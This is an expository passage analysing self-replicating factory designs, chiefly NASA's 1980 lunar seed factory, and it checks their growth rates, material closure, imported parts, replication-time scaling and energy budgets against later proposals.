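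The sum also starts too early. A lone seed needs a full year to build the second one, so if the first year goes on unpacking, there should be two seeds after two working years. The fast column has four. This can't be right on the team's own assumptions, because a factory with a replication time of one year can at most multiply its capacity by e (about 2.72) in a year. The column makes sense only for a seed that starts copying as soon as it lands. With the unpacking year put back, the time becomes 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), which shifts the results by about a year:

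| Working years | Calendar years | Output with yearly doubling (tons a year) | "Fast-exponential" output in the NASA table | The same, after a year of unpacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.24 million | 455,000 |
| 15 | 30 | 1.6 million | 184 million | 68 million |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion | 1.4 billion |

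Even if every part went to work immediately, the output after ten working years could not exceed 810,000 tons a year.

Fast growth of this kind also requires the factories to cooperate closely. By the tenth working year in the NASA table, more than 12,000 factories are finishing a new one every 43 minutes. Taken literally, that would put about 62,000 paving robots on a building site 120 metres across. A growing disc could avoid this crowding by spreading the work around its rim. It would still need power, materials and neighbouring machines ready so that each new machine could be put to use without delay, so yearly doubling is the safer assumption.

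The report's most dramatic projection is that after 18 years the factory would make more than 4 billion tons a year, roughly as much as all human industry at the time. This figure also assumes fast-exponential growth, and the report's table gives slightly less, 3.7 billion tons. If output doubled every working year instead, it would reach 13 million tons a year after 18 working years, which take 36 calendar years because the factory is idle at night. At that rate, the factory would need about 35 calendar years to make about 9 million tons of aluminium a year, which Frosch had thought possible after 20.

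Both of the table's columns put the factory's entire output into copying and leave out wear. The seed has four tons of mobile robots for assembly and repair, but the table sets aside no output for spare parts. The equation from the previous section can give a rough estimate of the effect, since with a half-year lag and no wear it closely matches yearly doubling. If a tenth of the equipment wore out in each working year, output after ten working years would be about 29,000 tons a year instead of 51,200. If customers also took half the output from the start, total output would be about 1,900 tons a year, including their half. The team expected the factory to avoid the second loss, from supplying customers, by growing first and switching to production later.

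### A robot that builds a robot

The team concluded that self-replicating machinery was credible and that NASA could begin work on a demonstration immediately. It proposed four phases, beginning with ready-made parts and ending with raw soil:

- In Phase A, a robot builds a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies and gives it a copy of its program. The duplicate must then build another, which is the Fertility Test described earlier.
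- In Phase B, the robot gets additional parts and also assembles useful products.
- In Phase C, it gets only metal ingots, bars and sheets. It needs machines to make parts from these, and those machines must be able to make their own parts too.
- In Phase D, it gets only ores and soil, so the system must also refine its materials and build the equipment for doing so.

The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two phases and Phase D to be the hardest. That fits the example of the robots and the missing fuses, because in Phase A somebody else has already done most of the work.

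*Realization*, the part of the report on how to carry out the programme, describes the first demonstration. Robot 1 fetches a base, circuit cards and arm sections from a parts depot and assembles Robot 2. It plugs in Robot 2's power cord, copies its own software onto a diskette, puts the diskette into Robot 2's computer and presses the start button. Robot 2 then builds Robot 3 in the same way. In a longer version, each robot builds two others, making seven robots after two generations. The robots could afterwards take one another apart and return the pieces to the depot, so the designers were to use bolts rather than glue or welds.

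The team estimated that a demonstration with ready-made parts would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. It found no fundamental obstacle, but engineers would have had to redesign robot arms and computers so that other robots could assemble them. Success would have shown that a robot could pass on the ability to assemble robots, and how long that assembly took. It would not have measured the mining, refining and part-making that occupy most of the lunar seed's machinery. A timeline for the whole programme, through to a system ready for use, was twenty years.

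NASA funded none of it. Frosch, the plan's most powerful supporter, left the agency when the presidential administration changed in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle suspect that resistance inside NASA encouraged the new leadership to turn it down. There is some evidence of such resistance. The engineer George Friedman later recalled the head of automation and robotics at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory saying that self-replication was too difficult, would take too long to develop and was unnecessary for the missions at hand. Frosch later mentioned no technical flaw in the idea. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that too many other problems got in the way before the administration ended.

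Von Tiesenhausen formally proposed a further study of replicating systems and how to make them fully self-sufficient, but apparently nothing came of it. Charles Rosen, who had founded the robotics division at the Stanford Research Institute, tried to interest the National Science Foundation in self-replicating robots, but it did not fund them either.

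## How much of itself a factory can make

The NASA team intended its lunar seed factory to make all its own parts from lunar soil. Most other designs import some components, usually microchips, so these imports have to grow as fast as the factory does.

*Feasibility*, the part of the NASA report on closure, divides it into matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can obtain all its materials and turn them into all its parts. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to run the copying. The NASA team rejected a nuclear plant as too hard to copy, but Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) suggests that machines could build reactors like the early British Magnox type from lunar materials. A factory has information closure if it can direct its own work. One whose robots take orders from people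 on Earth lacks it, even if it makes all its own parts.

A fully closed factory still takes in sunlight and soil. It just doesn't need anyone to supply them.

The Tukey ratio measures how far a factory falls short of matter closure. It divides the mass of outside supplies by the total mass of inputs needed for a copy, so full closure gives a ratio of zero. The ratio depends on what counts as an input. If a 100-ton copy contains 4 tons of imported parts, the ratio is 4 per cent by finished mass, but only 0.1 per cent if the inputs include 4,000 tons of raw soil. Finished mass is the more useful measure, since nearly all the soil goes back into the pit as slag.

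### Three tests for every part

The factory has to be able to make each part, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. Suppose that a copy of the imaginary workshop needs 2,000 ball bearings within a year. If no machine can grind the balls round enough, the bearings fail on quality. If the workshop can grind them but has steel for only 1,500, they fail on quantity. If it has enough steel but the grinder finishes only 1,000 bearings a year, they fail on speed, and the copy takes two years.

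If the workshop adds a better grinder, it has to make grinders too, and a grinder contains abrasive wheels, which need a kiln, which needs heat-resistant bricks. According to *Feasibility*, the list of parts stops growing only if each added part requires fewer than one further new part on average. If the average is one half, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part needs 500 more to make those, 250 more to make the 500, and so on, for a total of 2,000. With an average of 0.9 the total is 10,000, and with an average of 1 the list never ends. In practice the average should fall as the list grows, because the workshop probably already makes the grinder's bolts and motors.

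Some tools could help make their own parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* reports a suggestion that the lunar factory's laser could finish its own rough-cut mirrors to the accuracy it needs.

*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, another appendix to the report, describes how the NASA team went through this process for chemicals. The factory uses hydrofluoric acid to extract metals, so it needs fluorine. The fluorine comes from the mineral apatite, but extracting it takes sulphuric acid, which requires sulphur. The usual catalysts for making sulphuric acid are platinum and vanadium compounds, both scarce on the Moon, so the team substituted iron oxide or powdered ceramic. Hydrofluoric acid also corrodes ordinary pipes, so the plant needs special steel or a lining of wax or plastic. Microchips need small amounts of boron, and purifying boron takes chlorine and several other chemicals.

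The list stopped growing once it included 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 other chemicals. The team knew of no significant omissions, but it had not found a definite source of boron on the Moon.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued more generally that closure is possible. All existing machines are built from a finite number of kinds of part, so a finite number of operations can make them, and a still smaller number of machines can perform those operations. This argument holds for the world's industry as a whole, but it doesn't show that 100 tons of equipment is enough. The NASA report acknowledges that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

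### How much soil a copy needs

For raw materials, the team could put numbers on the test of quantity. The extraction ratio of an element is the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of it for one unit of finished machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of the element that the chemical plant recovers. The team set E at 0.93 for every element, a simplification based on earlier work.

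The factory needs nitrogen, for example, to make ammonia and nitric acid. The design allows 400 kilograms of it for a 100-ton seed, so O is 0.004. Soil from the Moon's dark plains contains about 95.4 parts per million, so I is 0.0000954. R is therefore 0.004 / (0.93 × 0.0000954), or about 45. The factory must process about 45 tons of soil per ton of machinery, or about 4,500 tons for a complete copy. Iron is so common that a factory made entirely of it would need only about 8 tons of soil per ton of machinery.

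The same soil can give up all its elements in turn. The ratio for the whole factory is therefore the highest ratio of any single element, and not the sum of them all. The team calculated it for three possible compositions:

| Composition of the factory | Elements | R for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar seed | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |
| "Demandite" | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
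| US industrial mix | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |

Demandite is an imaginary substance with the average composition of the non-fuel materials that Americans used in 1968. The industrial mix comes from American consumption between 1972 and 1976. Both describe what people in a rich economy with access to the whole Earth chose to use, not what a factory must contain.

Careful design greatly affects how much of itself a factory can make. *Lunar Demandite*, on materials for a lunar base, lists copper, sodium and the halogens (such as chlorine) as elements the Moon lacks. If copper wiring made up half a per cent of the factory's mass, copper alone would push R to about 370. The NASA design avoids this by cutting its wire from aluminium sheet.

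The figure of 45 for the lunar seed, though, is probably the team's starting assumption, slightly adjusted. The team began with a trial ratio of 40 and listed how much of each element a factory could extract at that ratio. The 400 kilograms of nitrogen comes from this list. Putting it back into the formula, with a more exact abundance and the 93 per cent recovery rate, gives 45.

The appendix separately estimates how much ammonia and nitric acid the factory needs. These would contain about 380 kilograms of nitrogen, so 400 is a reasonable allowance. But the same estimates use exactly the 200 kilograms of hydrogen available, including 5 per cent for losses, so the team seems to have divided up the available hydrogen rather than calculated how much the factory needs. The team regarded hydrogen as the critical element and warned that a major leak could endanger the whole factory.

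These scarce elements look easier to obtain now than they did in 1980. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, point out that ice near the lunar poles contains large amounts of hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon. A factory within reach of the ice could get all three without sifting thousands of tons of dry soil.

### Why the last few per cent cost so much

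All three compositions reach more than 90 per cent closure at extraction ratios between 2 and 14. According to *Feasibility*, the remaining closure takes ten to a thousand times as much soil, although the increase is much smaller for the 18-element seed.

Closure by mass gives scarce elements very little weight. Suppose the lunar factory processes only 10 tons of soil per ton of machinery instead of 45. It then recovers 10/45 of the nitrogen it needs, or 89 kilograms, and is 311 kilograms short. The shortfall is only 0.3 per cent of the mass of a 100-ton copy, but extracting it would take another 3,500 tons of soil.

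Building a bigger chemical plant doesn't get around the time needed to process soil, because the factory would have to copy the bigger plant as well. NASA estimates that each ton of chemical plant can process 52 to 261 tons of soil in a working year. With the demandite composition, a factory made only of chemical plant would need 6 to 31 working years to process enough soil for its own mass. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* describes an earlier design with a replication time of 500 years, which extracted 84 elements from asteroid material and had an extraction ratio of 26,800.

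These ratios count only elements, not the difficulty of making parts. Lunar soil is a fifth silicon, but having silicon doesn't mean the factory can make microchips. For parts, the NASA report cites studies that found 90 to 96 per cent closure, but in factories that made other products. One study was an MIT design for a factory in space. The National Space Society lists its inputs as about 150,000 tons, of which 4,900 came from Earth, mostly parts for klystrons (tubes that generate microwaves). That is 3.3 per cent of the inputs, or up to 4.9 per cent of the 100,000 tons of output. A factory that made machine tools and robots would probably need to import more.

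### Imports that double with the factory

The NASA team concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 per cent closure and import the rest. A 100-ton seed with 96 per cent closure that doubled every year would need 4 tons of imported parts in the first year, 8 in the second and 2,048 in the tenth. After ten years the factory would have grown about a thousandfold and imported about 4,000 tons, forty times the mass of the seed.

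Shipping 4,000 tons of parts is far better than shipping 100,000 tons of finished machinery, but it is still expensive. Metzger and colleagues assumed that landing a kilogram on the Moon requires launching four into low orbit, at $10,000 per kilogram. At that price, the launches would cost $160 billion. At the $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram that they expected from newer rockets, the launches would cost $24 billion to $38 billion. About half of that would be spent in the last year, and the following year would cost as much as the previous ten together.

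If rockets can deliver only 100 tons of parts a year, and imported parts make up 4 per cent of the machinery's mass, the factory can build at most 2,500 tons of new machinery a year, however large it has become. Its growth is then no longer exponential. If a tenth of the equipment also wears out each year, imported parts included, a 25,000-ton factory needs all 100 tons for replacements and can't grow. Salvaging chips from worn-out machines would let the factory grow larger.

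Better closure also raises the limit on the factory's size, but it adds few doublings. Halving the imported share from 4 to 2 per cent lets the factory grow twice as large on the same imports, which is only one more doubling. Going from 96 to 99 per cent closure allows two more doublings, so a factory that doubles every year would reach the limit about two years later.

### Five designs compared

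Designers have proposed several ways around this. In 1980 a workshop linked to the physicist Gerard O'Neill planned a lunar plant that would import about a tenth of each copy (*1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review*). Metzger and colleagues would import electronics at first and gradually learn to make them on the Moon. Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* replaces the parts that are hardest to make with simpler ones. Borgue and Hein's *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a small spacecraft that mines asteroids and carries a store of parts for its copies. Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* relies on people to run the factory and on Earth to supply its most complicated machinery.

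| Design | Closure by mass | Mass brought from Earth | Control | Claimed doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill workshop | 89% | 37 tons, then 4 tons per copy | not given for the lunar plant | 90 days |
| Metzger and colleagues | rises to 100% | 12 to 41 tons in all | remote at first, later automatic | about 8 months once closed |
| Ellery | 100% intended | one machine | automatic | about 4 months |
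| Borgue and Hein | 67% | 70 kg, then 23 kg per copy | partly from Earth | none |
| Shubov | "almost all" parts | not given | astronauts or remote operators | under a year, as an aim |

None of these doubling times was measured. Metzger and colleagues' figure follows from their assumption that a mature industry would triple every year.

Ellery's six-month generation time comes from a forecast that one machine on the Moon could become about a million within six years. If each machine made one copy every six months, there would be only 4,096 after six years. Reaching about a million requires each machine to make two copies every six months, so that the number triples. Ellery assumed the six months and did not derive them from the machine's design.

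The O'Neill workshop's plant weighs 37 tons and makes 33 tons of its copy in 90 days; the other 4 tons come from Earth. Seven doublings would give 128 plants and require 508 tons of imports, 256 of them in the last 90 days. The plant makes enough liquid oxygen to carry its imports from low orbit to the Moon, so that part of the transport grows with the factory, but the rockets that lift the parts off the Earth must still be supplied separately.

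The plant processes 60 tons of soil for each copy, an extraction ratio of only 1.8, which fits the NASA finding that the first 90 per cent or so of closure is easy to achieve. But the plant may not produce enough material for a full copy. The 60 tons of soil yield 23 tons of material: 8 of aluminium, 3 of iron and 12 of silicon. The other 10 tons of finished parts would have to be made of something else, such as glass or ceramics, or the chemical plant would have to be larger.

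Borgue and Hein's probe shows how misleading closure by mass can be. It can print 47 of its 70 kilograms, the structure and mechanical parts, from asteroid metal. The other 23 kilograms, including computers, sensors, wiring and solar cells, come from Earth, and copying stops when the supply runs out. Most of what the probe copies is its mining and copying equipment. An ordinary probe without that equipment would weigh only 25 kilograms, so each copy saves just 2 kilograms of launch mass. At that rate, a replicating probe would save launch mass only on missions with at least 24 probes, though Borgue and Hein put the threshold at roughly a dozen.

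Borgue and Hein kept the probe small mainly because they thought the AI of 2020 could not run a larger factory, a judgement that is now more out of date than the rest of their design.

Shubov's factory also depends on human operators, a kind of vitamin it cannot make itself. Shubov acknowledges that the team of astronauts must grow along with the factory. If the first factory needed 100 operators, one a thousand times as large would need 100,000, unless each operator could supervise more machines. Operators could run a factory on the Moon from Earth, but Mars and the asteroids are too far away for remote operation, so a factory there would have to import people and whatever they need to stay alive.

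Metzger and colleagues treat both kinds of dependence as temporary. The first machines landed on the Moon could not copy themselves. They would make cruder equipment from poor alloys, two and a half times as heavy for the same work, and later generations would improve on it. Operators on Earth would control the robots at first, but the robots would be nearly independent by the sixth generation. In a spreadsheet model with a new generation every two years, landing a total of 41 tons produces an industry of up to 40,000 tons. A slower version lands 12 tons and ends with an industry of 156 tons. It saves launch mass by holding the industry near 100 tons until it can make its own electronics, so imports do not grow with the industry.

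### Microchips

According to *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication (2022)*, metal 3D printing and new ways of processing materials have made self-replication with imported vitamin parts more realistic than ever. 3D printing helps least with microchips, which require extremely pure silicon, dust-free rooms and lithography machines to print the circuits. Chips need very little scarce material, though. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* estimates that 4 kilograms of boron would be enough for at least a ton of them.

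NASA's chip plant weighs 3 tons in the seed inventory and 7 in the fabrication appendix, but the difference hardly affects growth. Adding 4 tons to a 100-ton seed would lengthen its replication time by about 4 per cent if output stayed the same. Whether a plant of either size could make the chips is much less certain. Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tons of construction equipment and 10 tons of metal reinforcement just to build the clean laboratories in which chip-making could begin.

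In the first set of lunar machines proposed by Metzger and colleagues, electronics weigh about 390 kilograms out of 7.7 tons, or 5 per cent. The third generation makes 90 per cent of the electronics for its successor, the fourth 95 per cent, the fifth 99 per cent and the sixth all of them. Chips are the last electronics to be made locally, and the lithography machines that make them initially use chips from Earth. If electronics stayed at 5 per cent of the total mass, making 99 per cent of them locally would cut imports to 0.05 per cent. The factory could then double between six and seven more times than if it imported all its electronics before imports grew to the same mass. Metzger and colleagues insist on full closure because, in their model, launches grow exponentially even if Earth supplies only chips.

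Ellery would replace chips with vacuum tubes, the glass valves of early computers, arranged as simple neural networks. The motors would use electromagnets instead of rare-earth magnets, and a nickel-iron alloy would replace copper wire. Ellery's group had built motors with some printed parts, and a circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a desktop rover around obstacles. It had not yet printed any electronics, and running a factory is much harder than steering a small rover.

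The tubes also create a new gap, because their electrodes are made of tungsten and the soil of the lunar plains contains only about 0.36 parts per million of it. If tungsten made up even 0.1% of the factory's mass, the extraction ratio would be about 3,000, as high as for the whole American industrial mix. Ellery expects to get some materials from nickel-iron asteroids buried under the lunar surface, so the factory would also have to copy the equipment to find and excavate them.

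## What determines how long a copy takes

Nobody has measured how long a self-replicating factory takes to copy itself, because nobody has built one that starts from raw materials. A designer can improve on NASA's assumption of one year by comparing the factory with other things that copy themselves, or by calculating the number of operations or the amount of energy a copy requires.

Freitas and Merkle made the broadest comparison in their 2004 survey, which covers systems ranging from self-copying molecules to lunar factories. Sipper (2005), in *Book Review*, counted 3,278 references in it and judged it the definitive work on the subject.

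The survey maps possible designs along 137 dimensions, each a property the designer has to choose. Freitas and Merkle estimate that there are more than 10^70 possible kinds of replicator, which works out to a little over three choices per property on average. Several of the properties affect speed, including the number of parts a machine must handle to make a copy, how many kinds of part there are, how well the raw materials match what the machine needs, and how much of its energy goes into copying. But nobody had a formula for calculating replication time from all these choices.

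### From bacteria to lunar factories

For actual numbers, Freitas and Merkle turned to mass. They plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some built and some only proposed, and drew a trend line through the chart:

t = 1.78 × 10^7 · M^(1/4)

Here t is the time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A one-kilogram replicator should take about seven months, and one 10,000 times as heavy should take ten times as long. For a bacterium of 2.5 × 10^-16 kilograms, the line gives 37 minutes, which is about right, since *E. coli* can divide in 20 minutes under good conditions.

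The line is much less accurate for machines:

| System | Mass | Time from the trend line | Time in the survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lackner and Wendt's desert machines | about 20 kg | 1.2 years | about 140 days | 3 times faster |
| Solid printers (early 3D printers) | 200–500 kg | 2.1–2.7 years | 1–3 months | 8 to 32 times faster |
| NASA's lunar seed | 100 tons | 10 years | 1 year | 10 times faster |
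| Seed of Freitas's interstellar probe | 443 tons | 14.6 years | 53.7 years | 3.7 times slower |

Freitas and Merkle write that the desert machines, the lunar seed and the probe all lie close to the line. On their chart they do, because the chart covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass and the line rises by about five in time, so a factor of ten looks small. For anyone planning a lunar factory, though, it is the difference between ten doublings in a decade and one. Freitas and Merkle themselves describe the solid printers as about an order of magnitude below the line, and the lunar seed is just as far below it. (Counting the lunar nights would double its time and halve the gap.)

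The designs fit the trend line even less well when compared with one another. The probe's seed is 4.4 times as heavy as the lunar seed, so by the trend line it should take about 1.5 times as long to copy itself. The survey's figure for the probe is 54 times that for the lunar seed, although Freitas worked on both designs.

The times also come from assumptions rather than measurements. NASA's year was a convenient round number. The probe's 53.7 years follows from the mission schedule Freitas chose in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). He described a starship that would land its seed on a moon of a giant planet in another solar system. The seed would grow for 500 years into a factory of 346,000 tons, which would then spend another 500 years building a new starship. To grow 781-fold in 500 years, the seed has to grow by about 1.3 per cent a year, doubling every 53.7 years. If Freitas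 had allowed 250 years for each phase, the doubling time would have been half as long.

The NASA report attributes a replication time of 500 years to this earlier design, but 500 years is the length of the whole growth phase. The replication time is about 75 years, and the 53.7 years is the doubling time when new equipment is put to work as soon as it is ready.

The mass of the desert machines is doubtful too. In that design, only the whole colony can copy itself. The first colony would have about 500 robots and be the size of a football field. If the 20 kilograms is the mass of one robot, the robots alone would weigh 10 tons, not counting their solar panels, tracks and ovens. The trend line gives 5.6 years for 10 tons, about fifteen times the claimed time.

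Even for living things, the chart mixes several measures. Freitas and Merkle used the time between divisions for bacteria, the time to first flowering for trees, and gestation for mammals and birds. For a 60-kilogram person, the chart's line gives 1.6 years. A pregnancy takes about half that, but the child needs perhaps fifteen more years, about ten times the line's figure, before it can have children. Gestation is more like the time a factory needs to make a seed than the time it needs to make another full-sized factory.

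The line therefore roughly summarizes living things, with a few engineering proposals added, so it is weak evidence about factories. There were few other examples to plot. According to Freitas and Merkle, a 1998 conference offered $1,000 for the most original self-replicating machine demonstrated there, and nobody entered.

### Why a bigger factory might be slower

The quarter-power rule has a good explanation in biology. An animal's metabolic rate, the power its body uses, rises roughly as M^(3/4), probably because of how blood vessels and similar supply networks branch. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses only 1,000 times the power. If both need the same energy to build a kilogram of tissue, the heavier one takes ten times as long to build its own mass.

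For machines, simple geometry suggests instead that copying time grows with the cube root of mass. If everything in the imaginary workshop, including the parts, doubled in length, width and height while its robots and conveyors moved at the same speed, the workshop would weigh eight times as much. A copy would take twice as long, because every part would have to travel twice as far.

By the same rule, a smaller factory should copy itself faster. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* discusses a 50-kilogram automated machine shop that fits into a cubic metre, scaled down from an ordinary one of 6,250 kilograms in 125 cubic metres. The small shop should copy itself five times as fast by the third-power rule, or 3.3 times as fast by the quarter-power rule. Ordinary equipment limits how far a factory can shrink, because some of it has a minimum practical size, like the one-ton acid plant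 in the NASA design.

Freitas and Merkle reproduce J. Storrs Hall's proof that the third-power rule holds for a class of factories. In these factories, small machines make small parts, larger machines join them into bigger parts, and so on, with each stage an exact scale model of the one before. Finished goods leave through an opening whose area grows with the square of the factory's length, while the factory's mass grows with the cube. Doubling the length therefore gives eight times the mass but only four times the output.

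Hall also found that copying time would grow more slowly with mass if the stages could change shape. If each stage is 26 per cent longer and 41 per cent wider than the last, the stages can branch like a tree. Adding a stage then multiplies the factory's mass by 2.52 and its output by 2, so the copying time rises by 26 per cent. This follows the quarter-power rule, in which copying time grows as the fourth root of mass. For a thousandfold increase in mass, the copying time would rise 5.6-fold rather than tenfold. Hall cautioned that it was not yet clear whether anyone could design real assembly machinery in this shape.

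Under either rule, a factory that expanded as a single body would not grow exponentially, because each doubling would take longer than the one before. A seed that initially produced its own mass at a rate of once per year would, after t years, be (1 + t/4)^4 times its original size under the quarter-power rule and (1 + t/3)^3 times under the third-power rule. After ten years, it would be about 150 times its original size under the first rule and 81 times under the second. If it kept its initial growth rate per unit of mass and put every new part to work immediately, it would be about 22,000 times its original size.

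Building separate factories of a fixed size avoids the problem, since each copy works as fast as the original. NASA's spreading disc should avoid much of it too. Its solar roof grows with its floor, so the power per ton stays the same, although trips across the disc get longer.

Freitas and Merkle concluded from the trend line that replicators a metre or more across would take months or years to copy themselves unless they used nanotechnology, machinery built on the scale of molecules. Growing a millionfold takes 20 doublings, which they estimated would take 2 to 20 years. They argued that no investor would pay skilled operators for that long to end up with a nearly obsolete factory.

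Nanoscale replicators that copied themselves in 1,000 seconds could grow a millionfold much sooner than large machines could. Freitas and Merkle say this would take two and a half days, but the 20 doublings needed would take only five and a half hours. Their commercial argument against large machines is weaker than their argument about speed, because it assumes that the factory needs paid operators, starts at a millionth of its final size and sells nothing while it grows.

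### Counting operations

The count of operations that Hall used for molecular machines leaves out mass altogether. As a formula, it gives a copying time of

g = s / (n·a)

where s is the number of basic operations needed to build the machine, n is the number of arms or other tools it has, and a is the number of operations each tool performs per second. (Here g is a time, not the growth rate of the earlier sections.)

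Suppose a one-armed robot takes 10,000 operations to build and performs 100 an hour. It copies itself in 100 hours. A two-armed robot performs 200 operations an hour, but if it takes 20,000 operations to build, it still needs 100 hours, because the second arm doubles the work of copying as well as the speed.

This result holds only if the second arm doubles the work of making a copy. If 4,000 of the original operations went into a base and controller that both arms could share, copying the two-armed robot would take 16,000 operations and 80 hours. More arms would bring the time closer to 60 hours but never below it.

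Adding a specialised tool can work better than adding a second arm. Suppose the robot has a press that takes only 2,000 operations to build and performs 200 simple operations an hour. The whole machine takes 12,000 operations to build and performs 300 an hour, so it copies itself in 40 hours. But this requires keeping the press busy, so at least two thirds of the operations must be simple enough for it. If the press could do only a quarter of them, the arm would have to do the other 9,000, and the copy would take 90 hours.

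Hall's own examples are molecular machines, and they suggest how much specialisation might shorten copying time. The simple machine is a single robot arm with a radio-like receiver for instructions. It has 10 million atoms and places each one in about 10,000 small steps, at a million steps a second, so it copies itself in about 28 hours. The complex machine has about 100 specialised assembly lines for parts such as gears, shafts and motors. It has 200,000 times as many atoms, but Hall calculated that it could copy itself in two milliseconds. That is 50 million times faster than the simple arm, whereas by the trend line it should be about 21 times slower.

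Neither machine exists, and Hall chose extreme figures, so the millisecond figures mean little. The reversal is still instructive because it comes from giving each machine one short job. Getting started is difficult because the simple arm would need more than 600 years to build the complex system by itself, so Hall would first have the arm make many copies of itself.

### Parts, imports and instructions

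The number of parts can matter a great deal even when the total mass stays the same. With the 100-gram parts the NASA team assumed, the casting robot has 52 minutes for each batch of moulds. If parts averaged one kilogram, there would be a tenth as many, and the robot would have almost nine hours for each batch.

The size of the supplied parts also affects how much work copying takes. In 1996 Freitas conjectured that a replicator works most efficiently when its supplies are about the same size as its own parts (Freitas and Merkle call this the Efficient Replicator Scaling Conjecture). A robot made of centimetre-sized parts would need extra time to join millimetre-sized pieces together or cut large blocks down before it could use them.

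Ready-made parts save most of this work. A LEGO robot by Suthakorn and Chirikjian, one of the few working machines on the survey's chart, copies itself far faster than its mass would suggest. It is simple and joins ready-made pieces. The first versions also had human operators and, as Freitas and Merkle note, relied on fixtures in their surroundings to help with assembly. If the robot had to mould its own bricks and make its own motors, its mass would be the same but its copying time would be much longer.

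Importing some parts saves much more time than importing others. Freitas estimated that the robots in his probe's factory could make or assemble their own weight in ordinary parts in about a week, but would need 32 years to make the same weight of electronics. The electronics-making robots would have outweighed the whole seed, so Freitas had some of the robots copy themselves for the first 267 years before switching to electronics. Even so, computers and the robots that make them account for about 227 of the seed's 443 tons. A factory that could import its electronics would have far less to copy.

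That mass includes 54 tons of 1980 magnetic disks and tapes, which make up six memory stores of about 1.1 terabytes each. The same data would now fit on six memory cards. But the cards would help the first seed more than its successors, because memory cards are very hard to make.

Controlling the machine from outside also shortens copying. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a transmitter sends instructions one at a time, so the machine doesn't need its own computer or memory and doesn't have to copy them. This reduces s in Hall's formula. The transmitter and whoever writes its instructions must still keep up as the machines multiply, but one broadcast can direct any number of identical machines doing the same job.

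### Energy for each kilogram

The energy supply sets a minimum copying time, however few operations a copy takes. If building a kilogram of equipment takes E joules and the factory has p watts available per kilogram of existing equipment, a copy takes at least E / p seconds.

The nominal lunar seed has a mass of 100 tons and a power supply of 1.7 megawatts, or 17 watts per kilogram. A working year has about 31.6 million seconds, so in that time the seed can use about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of its copy. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), an extract from the NASA report, gives estimates of the power needed from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, or 150 to 3,600 megajoules per kilogram. If copying took the highest figure, a seed with only 1.7 megawatts would need almost seven working years.

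Aluminium extraction provides a rough check on the lunar seed's energy budget. For his probe, Freitas used an existing design for a 4,750-ton plant that extracts aluminium from lunar soil. The plant draws 40 watts per kilogram of its own mass and produces 1.74 kilograms of aluminium a second, so it uses 109 megajoules per kilogram of aluminium. The lunar seed's budget per kilogram is about five times that. If the seed only had to produce 100 tons of aluminium, it would have enough energy to finish in about 74 days.

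The seed needs more energy because it must also extract scarce elements and turn everything into machinery. The aluminium plant uses about 6 megajoules per kilogram of soil. If the seed's chemical plant used the same amount, processing 4,000 tons of soil would take about 245 megajoules per kilogram of finished machinery, a little less than half the 540-megajoule budget. The rest would go to casting, cutting, making chips and moving things. The budget is therefore plausible, but it doesn't confirm the one-year replication time, because the team assumed that time before estimating the power.

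Freitas and Merkle estimate that *E. coli* needs far less energy to copy itself, about 48 megajoules per kilogram when it feeds on glucose, partly because glucose, unlike lunar soil, is already refined. But the bacterium's main advantage is power. To divide in 20 minutes, it must use about 40,000 watts per kilogram, more than 2,000 times what the lunar seed has.

Hall's complex molecular system would need much more power than that. According to Freitas and Merkle, a very efficient molecular mill uses about 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. Even with that efficiency, copying in two milliseconds would take 50 megawatts for every kilogram of machinery. Supplying that power and removing the waste heat would probably slow the system down long before it reached Hall's speed.

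In Freitas's probe, by contrast, energy was not the limit. The seed has a 412-megawatt power supply, left over from the starship, but its machines use only 17.9 megawatts at first. (Freitas and Merkle give the 412 megawatts as its initial consumption, which is a mistake.)

### Lackner and Wendt's desert machines

Klaus Lackner, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Wendt, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin, planned self-replicating machines for deserts on Earth. According to Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself*, the two friends started in 1992 with the problem of turning carbon dioxide into rock. They decided that nobody could afford enough machinery unless it built itself.

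Their design, published in 1995, is a colony of specialised robots called auxons that run on sunlight, dirt and air. Some scrape up the top inch of soil and others carry it to electric ovens, which extract metals and silicon. Other robots shape these into parts and solar panels and assemble them. Freitas and Merkle describe robots of 10 to 30 centimetres, about one for every 10 square metres, moving on a grid of ceramic tracks that supplies their electricity. Kilns 8 metres long make more track. The colony was to double every three to six months. It has no central computer, and each robot reacts only to what happens nearby.

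The chemistry uses only the ten most common elements in desert soil. Hot silicon removes oxygen from iron, magnesium and other metals and becomes quartz. Carbon then removes the oxygen from the quartz, which recovers the silicon and produces carbon monoxide. Hydrogen turns the carbon monoxide into carbon and water, and electricity splits the water to recover the hydrogen. Carbon also removes the oxygen from aluminium. After the first supply of silicon and carbon, the cycle needs no outside chemicals.

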